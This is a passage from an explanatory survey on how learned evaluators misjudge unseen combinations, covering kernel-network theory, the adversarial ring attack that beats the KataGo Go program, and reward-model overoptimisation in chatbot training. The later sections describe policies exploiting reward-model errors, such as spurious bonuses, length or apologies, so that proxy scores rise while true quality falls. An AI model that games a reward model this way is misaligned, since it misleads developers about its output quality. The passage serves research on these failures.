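With S = 0.5, the network represents only single parts and the score for the two medicines together is 5. With S = 0.4, a fifth of the representation goes to the combination and the score is about 2.9, just below the 3 for A alone, so the optimiser now correctly chooses A alone. This is luck, because the score would still be about 2.9 if the two medicines together were worth 10.

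The researchers also derived the leak for a task where the right answer really is a sum. Each of two parts has a hidden value, for example from −4 to 4, and the training data contain every pair in which at least one part has one of *p* chosen values. If the values average zero, the model multiplies the true answer for every unseen pair by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

With S = 0.4, m is 0.67 if the data cover only pairs that include a zero, 0.8 with two chosen values, and 0.89 with four. The scores of all unseen pairs shrink in the same proportion, so their order stays right. But at m = 0.67, an unseen pair worth 5 scores 3.3 and ranks below a seen pair worth 4. In this task, the shrinkage makes an optimiser a little conservative about combinations that nobody has judged.

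Depth generally makes the leak worse. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that in random networks with a common activation function, the share for the full combination approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. At a share of 1, a network would act as a lookup table, fitting its training data perfectly but predicting nothing useful for inputs it hasn't seen.

### Shortcut bias

Shortcut bias is more harmful because it can make a model wrong about every unseen case. In the table of letters, two of the three training styles are good for condolence letters, and two of the three are bad for tax letters. A model can therefore get four of the six training cases right with the rule "condolence letters are good and tax letters are bad", and memorise the other two. The rule is wrong about both letters in the unseen row.

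Lippl and Stachenfeld tested the same structure with six possible values for each feature, three in each category, and varied how much data they withheld. In the hardest version, which left out the whole fourth row, context alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers. Each kernel model got either all the unseen cases right or all of them wrong, depending on how strongly it represented pairs of parts compared with single parts. In an easier version that left out fewer combinations, context predicted only 9/16 of the training answers, and a much wider range of models succeeded.

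The theorem gives the form of the prediction, but not which of several possible sums the model will learn. A developer could have every relevant pair in the data, use a network able to learn the right rule, and still get a model that uses the shortcut because the data are lopsided. Changing the activation function or the number of layers could also switch a model between the right rule and the shortcut.

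### Tests on image networks

Practical networks change their internal features during training, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore trained three common designs on tasks built from pictures. They trained convolutional networks, which look for local patterns, on handwritten digits. They trained residual networks, whose layers add corrections to earlier ones, and Vision Transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on small photographs of objects such as animals and vehicles. Each picture stood for one part, and they repeated the experiment ten times, shuffling which category played which role.

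In the addition task, the convolutional networks were trained on 20,000 samples and the other two types of network on 40,000. For unseen pairs, all three types gave answers that were roughly proportional to the correct ones but compressed, as expected from the memorisation leak. Training on more varied pairs reduced the compression, as did placing the two pictures further apart, which made the convolutional networks represent them more separately. Convolutional networks with more fully connected layers did worse.

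In the context task, all three designs did better than chance on the two easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest, with 30,000 samples for the convolutional networks and 40,000 for the others. Accuracy below chance suggests a shortcut, since a network that had learned nothing would be right half the time. A sum over parts and seen combinations explained more than 95% of the variation in the convolutional networks' answers, though it fit less well when the digits were close together.

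These results support the theory in general, but not its exact numbers. The convolutional networks' internal representations changed substantially during training, and the size of the leak did not follow the formula. The correct answers in both tasks were also sums over seen parts and combinations, so the networks did not need to learn anything else. The same is true for the three training cases for the medicines, which add perfectly. It is less true for a large preference dataset, where interactions among some parts may give clues about others.

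### The lowest-degree function

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, where they studied inputs that are each 1 or −1. Any function of such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of the inputs, and the degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. When part of the input space is missing from the training data, many functions fit the data equally well. Several kinds of network learn a function close to the one that puts the least weight on high-degree products.

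The product x₀x₁ is 1 when the inputs agree and −1 when they differ. If training omits the case where both inputs are −1, the function x₀ + x₁ − 1 fits the other three cases exactly and contains no product. Transformers learned something very close to this function. In the missing case, the function gives −3, while the right answer is 1. For the two medicines, the lowest-degree function is again the plain sum, which gives a score of 5.

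A three-person vote shows the same thing with more parts. Let 1 be a yes and −1 a no, and suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in the training data. The lowest-degree function that matches the majority in the remaining cases is

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

If the first two voters vote no and the third votes yes, the formula gives 1, so it predicts that the motion passes with one vote for and two against.

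Abbe and colleagues proved this tendency for random-features models, which are close relatives of kernel models, and for some linear networks. It arises in random-features models because training favors small weights, and with *d* inputs, a term of degree *k* requires squared weights that grow at least as fast as dᵏ. The proof applies when the function depends on only a few of a very large number of inputs. The evidence for Transformers is experimental. The main tests used 15 inputs, ten repetitions and a Transformer in which every position can draw on every other.

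This tendency has several exceptions. Ordinary networks with four hidden layers put some weight on the higher-degree term, as did a type of two-layer network that changes its features a great deal. Large learning rates increased that weight. The tendency could also disappear when nearly all the inputs mattered. A Transformer trained on a product of four inputs, with no irrelevant inputs, almost recovered the true function.

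One exception occurs with causal attention, which most chatbots use and which lets each position draw only on earlier ones. The researchers held one of two inputs at 1 during training and measured how much weight the network gave to the true product. Without explicit position information, the weight was 0.55 and 0.47 for two placements of the inputs and at most 0.15 for the other six. With position information, it was at most 0.17. Even a weight of 0.55 gives the wrong answer when the fixed input changes to −1 and the other is 1, because the output is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 and the true product is −1.

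### How far better designs help

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models to find out how much their design matters. The models had to name several attributes of an object, such as its shape, size and colour, in combinations missing from their training data. For example, a model that had seen yellow apples and green bananas might have to recognise a green apple.

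Almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations, and none did well on attribute values it had never seen. For new combinations of familiar values, results depended on how much the combination had in common with the training images. On two of the six datasets, most models scored close to 100% when every test object shared at least two attributes with some training image, but did poorly when some test objects shared only one. This fits the three-part examples above, where the results depended on which pairs had been seen.

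The most successful design used a separate sub-network for each attribute, and improved on the best standard network by an average of 21.38%. It also multiplied the number of parameters several times over. The researchers' own compromise, the Attribute Invariant Network, separates only the first layer and the final outputs. These are the percentages of unseen combinations with every attribute right, on four of the datasets:

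| Dataset | Standard network (ResNet-18) | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate sub-networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| Extra parameters | None | 6.4–16% | 300–600% |

Across all six datasets, the compromise gained an average of 23.4 points over the standard network. Training for up to 240 times as many steps did not change the general pattern. Camposampiero and colleagues conclude that networks still substantially fail at the problem, even when designed for it.

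The gains are also of limited use to an evaluator. Separate sub-networks help because an apple's colour has no bearing on whether it is an apple, so each attribute can be identified without the others. An evaluator judging organic unities has to consider the parts together. Separate sub-networks could help it recognise that a patient is taking both A and B, but something else would have to supply the −9.

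### Signs of the same failures in reward models

Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models, including the ones used as reward models for chatbots. The closest study of such evaluators is *What do Reward Models Memorize?* by Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026). They fine-tuned a small Llama model on two sets of human preferences, with about 58,000 and 137,000 comparisons. They trained the reward model on 25 random subsets of each dataset, then compared how confidently it chose the preferred answer when a comparison was in its training data and when it was not.

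Both failures have counterparts in the results. The reward models relied on shortcuts such as length and compliance with the request. In the dataset with answers from 21 chatbots, they associated each chatbot's style with how much people usually liked it. When a usually disliked chatbot gave the better answer, the models could partly memorise that exception if it was in the training data, but did much worse if it was not. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that much of what the models memorised was easy comparisons with a clear winner. They conclude that such reward models cannot yet judge quality where it depends on context. But the study's held-out comparisons came from other users in the same datasets and were not selected as unseen combinations, so it doesn't test the additive rule.

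*Position* (2026) tested three robot reward models on ranking pairs of robot attempts. On simple tasks such as picking up an object and placing it, they ranked 72% to 77% of pairs correctly, but their accuracy approached chance as tasks became more complex. On videos of failed attempts, all three gave rising scores even while the failure was happening. The paper attributes this to a lack of recorded failures in the training data. If a model has seen reaching, gripping and lifting almost entirely in successful attempts and adds up credit for each, it will also reward an attempt that combines them badly.

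### Learned features

Networks that learn new features can sometimes handle unseen combinations that a kernel model cannot. Lippl and Stachenfeld showed this with a task in which a network had to judge whether two items belonged together, using six items in two hidden groups. If A matches B and B matches C, the network should infer that A matches C. No sum can do this, for the same reason that no sum handles the two switches. Networks with large initial weights, which behave like kernel models, learned the training pairs but failed on the rest. Networks with tiny initial weights had to develop their own features, and they succeeded. Their individual units responded alike to all the items in a group, so whatever the network learned about one item applied to the others.

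This suggests how an evaluator could judge the medicines correctly. If its data show that A is in the same drug class as D, and that D is dangerous with B, it could infer that A is dangerous with B too. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) gives further evidence that such features matter. In it, deep convolutional networks that could not change their features failed to learn hierarchical functions efficiently, even when a network of the same design generated those functions.

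Learning features does not always solve the problem, though. The same small networks that learned the hidden groups still relied on the shortcut in the hardest context task. Convolutional networks generalized about groups of digits only when the two digits were some distance apart in the image.

Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, tested whether fine-tuned language models follow a related theory. They gave Llama and Qwen models results of contests between sports teams, or between poker hands, that fitted a ranking from 1 to 9, except that number 6 beat number 4. The combination here is a pair of competitors, not the parts of one outcome. According to the theory, the model gives each competitor a rank, predicts unseen contests purely from the difference in ranks, and can memorise the exception only for the contest where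 it occurred.

The exception also distorts the ranks. It lowers the competitors above the irregular stretch and raises those below it, possibly far enough for the model to predict that number 7 beats number 3. The language models made this mistake when the researchers penalised large changes to their weights. In other settings, some models predicted contests across the irregular stretch well, while others were wrong more than half the time. Labelling one bad combination can therefore make an evaluator less accurate about unlabelled combinations.

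### Pretraining and reasoning

A combination missing from the preference data may still appear in a language model's pretraining text. Pharmacology books list many dangerous pairs of medicines, so a reward model built on such a language model may have information about A and B that was missing from the comparisons. Cheng and Lippl found some benefit of this kind. Their models generalized better when poker hands were ranked in the true order than in the reverse order, which contradicts what the models had learned in pretraining. In Camposampiero and colleagues' experiments, however, vision models pretrained on photographs generally did worse than those trained from scratch.

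Pretraining can also lead a model to extrapolate wrongly. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) used a sine wave and a polynomial that are almost identical over one stretch and then diverge. They gave several models data from the shared stretch and measured their errors beyond it. On the sine wave, a network trained from scratch had an error of 155.9%, while TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, had an error of 8.9%. When the data came from the polynomial, TimesFM still predicted a wave, and its error was 99.8%. It did well on the sine wave because its pretraining favored a continuation that happened to be correct.

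The form of the input also mattered. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, had an error of 226.2% on the raw sine data but 0.1% when the researchers supplied the sine and cosine of each input, without changing its weights. Aguilar and colleagues prove that when two processes are close enough and the data noisy enough, no test within the training range can reliably distinguish them. Their main example has one variable and no combinations, but an evaluator of the two medicines has the same difficulty and needs outside information to determine that the pair is worth −4 and not 5.

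An evaluator that reasons in words before giving a score can also recall what each medicine does, notice that both slow breathing, and conclude that they are dangerous together. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, studied how language models learn to recombine steps in this way, using puzzles about transforming strings of text. After learning to imitate worked solutions and then training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, the models could solve unseen combinations of steps, including longer chains than any in training. Practice on combined steps worked better than practice on single ones. When the researchers left a step out of the reinforcement learning, practising it alone did not make up for the omission, but practising combinations that used it did.

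Kong and colleagues trained models to solve problems rather than judge outcomes, and a program could check every answer. Training an evaluator in the same way would require correct values for at least some combinations. For medicines, those values might come from clinical records, but for Moore's organic unities they would have to come from people's judgments of the wholes.

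## Go programs that evaluate the whole board

The rules of a board game decide who won, so a network can learn from thousands of complete games without anyone having to judge them. The value of a piece also depends heavily on where the other pieces are. Programs that learned to evaluate whole positions overtook those that added up points for features, first in Go and then in chess. But some of the strongest Go programs can be beaten with beginners' moves that lead to a shape the programs evaluate incorrectly.

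### From adding up pieces to predicting the winner

Early chess programs were component-wise scorers. Leaving aside the king, the evaluation that Claude Shannon proposed in 1950 was

score = 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5W + 0.1M

The letters Q, R, B, N and P stand for White's number of queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns minus Black's. W is the difference in weak pawns, such as two on the same file, and M is the difference in available moves. Whether a pawn is weak depends on the other pawns, so W is an interaction, which Shannon added by hand. Later programmers added many more, such as a bonus for keeping both bishops. Search made up for much of what the lists left out. If a queen was about to be trapped, the program could play the moves forward until the queen was captured, and the sum for that later position would be correct.

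DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the sum of separate scores with a network that predicts the result from the whole position. The network learned only from games AlphaZero played against itself. In a 1,000-game match published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. The programs also used different search methods and hardware, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the evaluation.

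Stockfish's developers made a closer comparison in 2020, when they added a small network to their existing program. They reported that the new version won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous one. The network learned from the scores Stockfish gave positions after searching ahead, so some of its advantage may have come from predicting, without search, results that the old evaluation could reach only by searching several moves ahead.

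### Stones, liberties and eyes

Go is harder to score part by part because all the stones are identical. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

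An eye is an empty point inside a group. The opponent can fill it only as the final, capturing move, so a group with two eyes is safe. Suppose 20 surrounded stones count +20 for their owner if they live and −20 if they die. They are worth −20 with no eyes or with either eye alone, and +20 with both. The interaction between the eyes is 20 + 20 + 20 − 20 = 40 points, which is the full difference in value between living and dying. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses this kind of dependence to measure tension, by adding moves to a position and recording how a program's forecast of who will own each point changes.

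KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, became the strongest Go program available to the public. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview from March 2026, explains how it works. A network takes in the board and returns promising moves and each player's chance of winning. A search then plays out some of those moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. KataGo plays better with the search than with the network alone, so it uses the search when it plays games against itself. The network is then trained on those games to imitate the stronger play and predict the winner. In earlier designs, each layer of the network passed information only between neighbouring points. Wu found that the network improved greatly once each part of it could use a summary of the whole board.

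KataGo learns to judge positions from the results of games it plays against itself, and its play is not perfect. A position counts as good for Black if Black went on to win. If both sides overlook the same danger, the result won't reflect it.

### How the ring attack works

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned by playing KataGo instead of itself. It could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see the network's weights. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could find moves that a good player would punish but KataGo would not. The researchers trained it first against weak early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

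The adversary first learned to get KataGo to pass, and so end the game, when KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained the adversary again. It then learned to capture ring-shaped groups, after using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training.

The adversary begins by placing a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that eventually form a closed loop. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere, and captures it. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary set up the inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with moves that someone with a few months' experience might find. In a typical game, KataGo's estimated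 chance of winning is over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player, and it ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. But its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied its games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server without help from a computer. He also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

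### Why searching further helps only partly

Wang and colleagues measured how often the adversary beat the original KataGo network at different amounts of search. A visit is one step of the search, roughly one position examined:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

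They estimate that KataGo is already better than any human at 128 visits. At ten million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

Search can correct the evaluation if it reaches the capture. The researchers took ten winning positions in which KataGo had played a losing move at 1,600 visits, and at 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. But when a line of play stops before the capture, the search relies on the same network's mistaken evaluation. The adversary also learned to set longer traps. Against a version of KataGo that searched little, it captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to save it, compared with 8.4 moves against one that searched 10 million positions. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move at 1 billion.

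### What the network misjudges

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself caused the error by comparing pairs of almost identical boards. They changed the colour of one or two stones, or moved a stone by one point, so that the ring no longer closed. The change did not affect the groups' liberties, their safety or the best next move, and it shifted the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

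This failure is almost the opposite of the one Moore's principle predicts for a sum. The network responds to how the stones combine, but it gives great weight to a combination that makes no difference here.

The researchers then looked at the activations, the numbers that the network's internal units produce as it processes a board. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three channels (sets of units covering the whole board) had sharply different activations for the closed and the broken ring. Their activations also differed between the original network and a later one trained on ring positions, but not when the researchers moved a stone in a loop that was already broken. This links the channels to rings but doesn't show that they cause the misjudgment. The researchers did not alter the channels to see whether the evaluation improved, and smaller differences between the two networks appeared in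 earlier layers.

Wu proposed a mechanism in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post. KataGo's network is convolutional, so most of its information travels one point at a time. One way to count a group's liberties with little computation is for each stone to add its own to the total it receives from one neighbour and pass the result to the next. Suppose 20 stones form an open chain and each touches one empty point of its own. Any stone can add the totals arriving from its left and right to its own liberty and get 20. If the chain closes into a ring, the totals keep going round and growing. After 30 steps, each stone has received 30 liberties from each side, so it counts 61 instead of 20.

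On this account, the network evaluates the whole board, but within that evaluation it adds up counts from separate parts, which gives the right total for every group without a large loop. To count the other groups correctly, it would need to keep track of which points it had already included, which would take more of its capacity and seldom be useful. Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly what happened, but he had no direct evidence of the counting. He found that the error disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the group inside stayed surrounded.

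In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives another example of a local rule that rings break. Players judge whether an eye is real by the four points diagonal to it, and if the opponent holds two of them, the eye is usually false. In a ring, two eyes that look false can keep the group alive, because the stones on either side of each eye connect around the ring. People also get this wrong at first, but usually understand it soon after someone explains it.

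### Training on the attack

In December 2022, Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from ring positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then gave it more training against a defended network from May 2023, and it started to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the exercise with later networks. These are the results for the ring attack, each time with an adversary trained against the network in question or one much like it:

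| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | With the most search tested |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no ring training | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The rise after May 2023 does not mean that the defence weakened KataGo, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the later networks had a different design. Each round of defence stopped the attack it targeted. After Wu added positions from the December attack, that attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network had used only 9% as much computing power as that network, and it was still improving when the researchers stopped.

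Tseng and colleagues also ran the contest automatically for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against KataGo. With a modest amount of search, KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. All nine adversaries attacked rings. They varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, but these changes make little difference to a human defender.

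One adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give up two stones, apparently because KataGo predicted that it could take one back. The recapture would have repeated an earlier position, which the rules forbid. Wu reported in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 post about the research, that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the repetition rule he set. He added that the version almost never matters, and that similar shapes occur fairly often in real games and are usually harmless. KataGo's training therefore included many examples of the rule and of the shape, but hardly any of the order of moves in which the two together decide the game. It treated the combination as harmless too, much as the simple networks in Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory add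 up the parts of an unseen pair. Further training on such positions cut this adversary's wins from 91% to none in 200 games.

By March 2026, KataGo correctly evaluated the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, according to the Go Magic interview. Wu still called the underlying problem "unsolved", and expected the network to fail on some rings that are large enough and have the right combination of other features. He gave no win rates for a new adversary against the 2026 networks to compare directly with the 56% from 2024.

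### Rare positions or an unsuitable design

Under Wu's counting theory, the failure comes from both the convolutional design and the scarcity of rings. He estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the network is hardly penalized in training for a count that fails on them. Scarcity clearly matters, since within two months of the first ring positions entering the practice games, the network's predictions for many of them had changed dramatically.

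The evidence that convolution causes the mistake is weaker. Other convolutional Go programs make it too, but they also learned from their own games, in which rings are presumably just as rare. To separate the two explanations, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, in which information can pass between any two parts of the board in a single step. It reached the level of top professionals. A ring adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, and even the original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The transformer had only 16 layers, so a deeper one might do better, but it also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where distances are short. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the error, although it may make it worse. Tseng and colleagues cite a hybrid of the two designs that resisted ring positions better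 than a convolutional network of similar size, though not fully.

They suspect that self-play is part of the cause. A program that judges a ring safe won't defend it, and an opponent that agrees won't attack it, so their games rarely expose a mistaken evaluation. More self-play may not help, since the transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger.

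The scarcity of examples explains why the error arose better than why it persisted. By May 2024 KataGo had practised on rings for well over a year, but it still lost to a slightly different one. In his comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu notes that rings differ in ways that include their size, the size of any eye, the state of the group inside, the number of liberties on each side and whether they contain another ring. Eight yes-or-no features like these would make 256 cases. Wu's explanation is that too little of what KataGo learns from ordinary fights carries over to rings. The results of the nine rounds suggest that too little also carries over from one ring to another. Training on more examples fixes the cases they cover and some similar ones, but a network that had learned the general rule would not need an example of each kind of ring.

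### Game results and deliberate opponents

KataGo's errors cannot come from biased or persuadable judges, because the rules of Go determine the winner. They are also easier to correct than a reward model's errors. When KataGo loses a ring of stones it had evaluated as safe, the result exposes the mistake and provides a reliable label for further training. When a reward model overrates an essay, there is no such label unless a person reads the essay and notices the mistake.

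The attack also depended on an opponent that was trying to win. KataGo is an optimiser using a learned evaluator, because its search looks for positions that its network rates highly. In ordinary play, this very rarely led it to lose a large ring. The adversary had to set up the inner group, let KataGo enclose it and keep the danger hidden for dozens of moves. Learning how to do this took computing equivalent to thousands of days on a single graphics processor. A weakness this hard to find might never affect an optimiser that isn't looking for it.

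A policy trained against a reward model may find the model's errors without an opponent. The adversary gained nothing when KataGo merely misjudged a position, because it still had to win the game under the real rules. A policy is rewarded whenever the reward model overrates an output, so following the score can lead it to the error. KataGo's practice games also end in a true result, which limits how far its evaluation can drift from what wins against itself. A chatbot trained against a fixed reward model gets no result other than the score.

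## Chatbot reward models under heavy optimisation

When a developer trains a chatbot against a reward model, the score goes up, but the developer can't easily tell when the answers stop getting better. Finding out directly would require people to judge thousands of answers at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of the people.

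### A large model in place of people

They called this 6-billion-parameter model the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth in the experiment. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy's answers against a proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the resulting answers.

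The experiments used two optimisation methods: reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

One of the test questions was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers the proxy picked:

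| Answers to choose from | Proxy's choice | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A sentence describing a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A sentence about potholes | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy picked the right answer from ten candidates, but from larger sets it picked complete sentences that define something. This could reflect a simple bonus for length or a missed interaction, since a definition is a good answer to some questions and a bad answer to this one. The gold model also scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer, so "true" quality in this experiment is only a larger reward model's score.

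### The fitted curves

Individual questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. To compute it, take each answer the optimised policy gives, divide its probability under the optimised policy by its probability under the original, and average the logarithm of that ratio. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score R follows

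best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The score is 0 for the original policy, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. In the best-of-n curve, *a* is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and *b* controls how quickly further optimisation eats into it. The slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b, where the score is a²/4b. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, with a score of 1:

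| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A developer with these values would get better results by choosing among 10 answers than among 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Distances under the two methods are not comparable, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the original policy for the same improvement.

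The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

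### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy would explain why answers turn out worse than their scores suggest, but not why they get worse as the proxy score rises. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. An answer with a proxy score of 4 is then worth 2 on average, and one with a score of 6 is worth 3. Both scores overstate the answer's value, but choosing a higher proxy score still gives a better answer on average.

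Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy would learn to reward length without limit, and the policy would keep lengthening its answers after the extra text had stopped helping.

Bad labels can't explain the fall, because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. The experiment does not distinguish between the other two explanations. If the best length is the same for every question, even a component-wise scorer could learn it by giving length a score that rises and then drops. If the best length depends on the question, the proxy has missed an interaction between length and question.

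### Low average error and a poor policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that a reward model can be accurate on average over its training distribution and still produce a bad policy when optimised. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates how this happens with three possible answers. The original policy gives the first two answers 49% of the time each and the third 2%. The answers' true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score.

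Suppose the spurious score is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the third answer has the highest reward despite having the lowest quality. The reward model still correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the original policy, because the third answer seldom comes up.

With a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Weakening the penalty gives:

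| Penalty λ | Share of the third answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0.40 |

The average reward rises at every step, while quality first rises and then falls, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. At first the policy mainly replaces the second answer with the first, which improves quality. Later it replaces both with the third.

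The spurious bonus adds 0.4 to the reward, which multiplies the third answer's weight by e^(0.4/λ), or about 55 when λ is 0.1 and about 485 million when λ is 0.02. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the loss from optimising a proxy instead of the true reward can grow exponentially with the size of the proxy's error and with the inverse of the penalty.

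A more accurate reward model helps, but the accuracy needed depends on how rare the bad answer is. If an answer has probability *p* in the test data, an average error of ε allows an error as large as ε/p on that answer. With an average error of 0.01, the reward could be off by 0.5 for an answer with a probability of 2%, and by 10,000 for a one-in-a-million answer. These are worst cases, and trained networks may rarely come near them, but optimisation favours the answers that come nearest.

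The argument applies whatever makes the reward model score the third answer highly. The cause could be a single spurious feature. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The cause could also be a combination absent from the model's training data, such as the two medicines that help separately but are dangerous together.

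### Other training methods and more data

Some later methods train the policy directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length was not the only cause, although smaller models relied on it more than larger ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern of over-optimisation across reinforcement learning, direct methods and selection among finished answers.

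Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that selection could achieve rose roughly linearly with √log M, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The trend held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

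√log M grows slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 2.5 to 3.6, and another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would raise it only to 4.3. Aouad and colleagues also conclude that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent random draw, so knowing that one answer is good doesn't help predict whether another is. It doesn't divide answers into parts, so its good fit isn't evidence about whether proxies miss interactions between them.

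### The highest-scoring words

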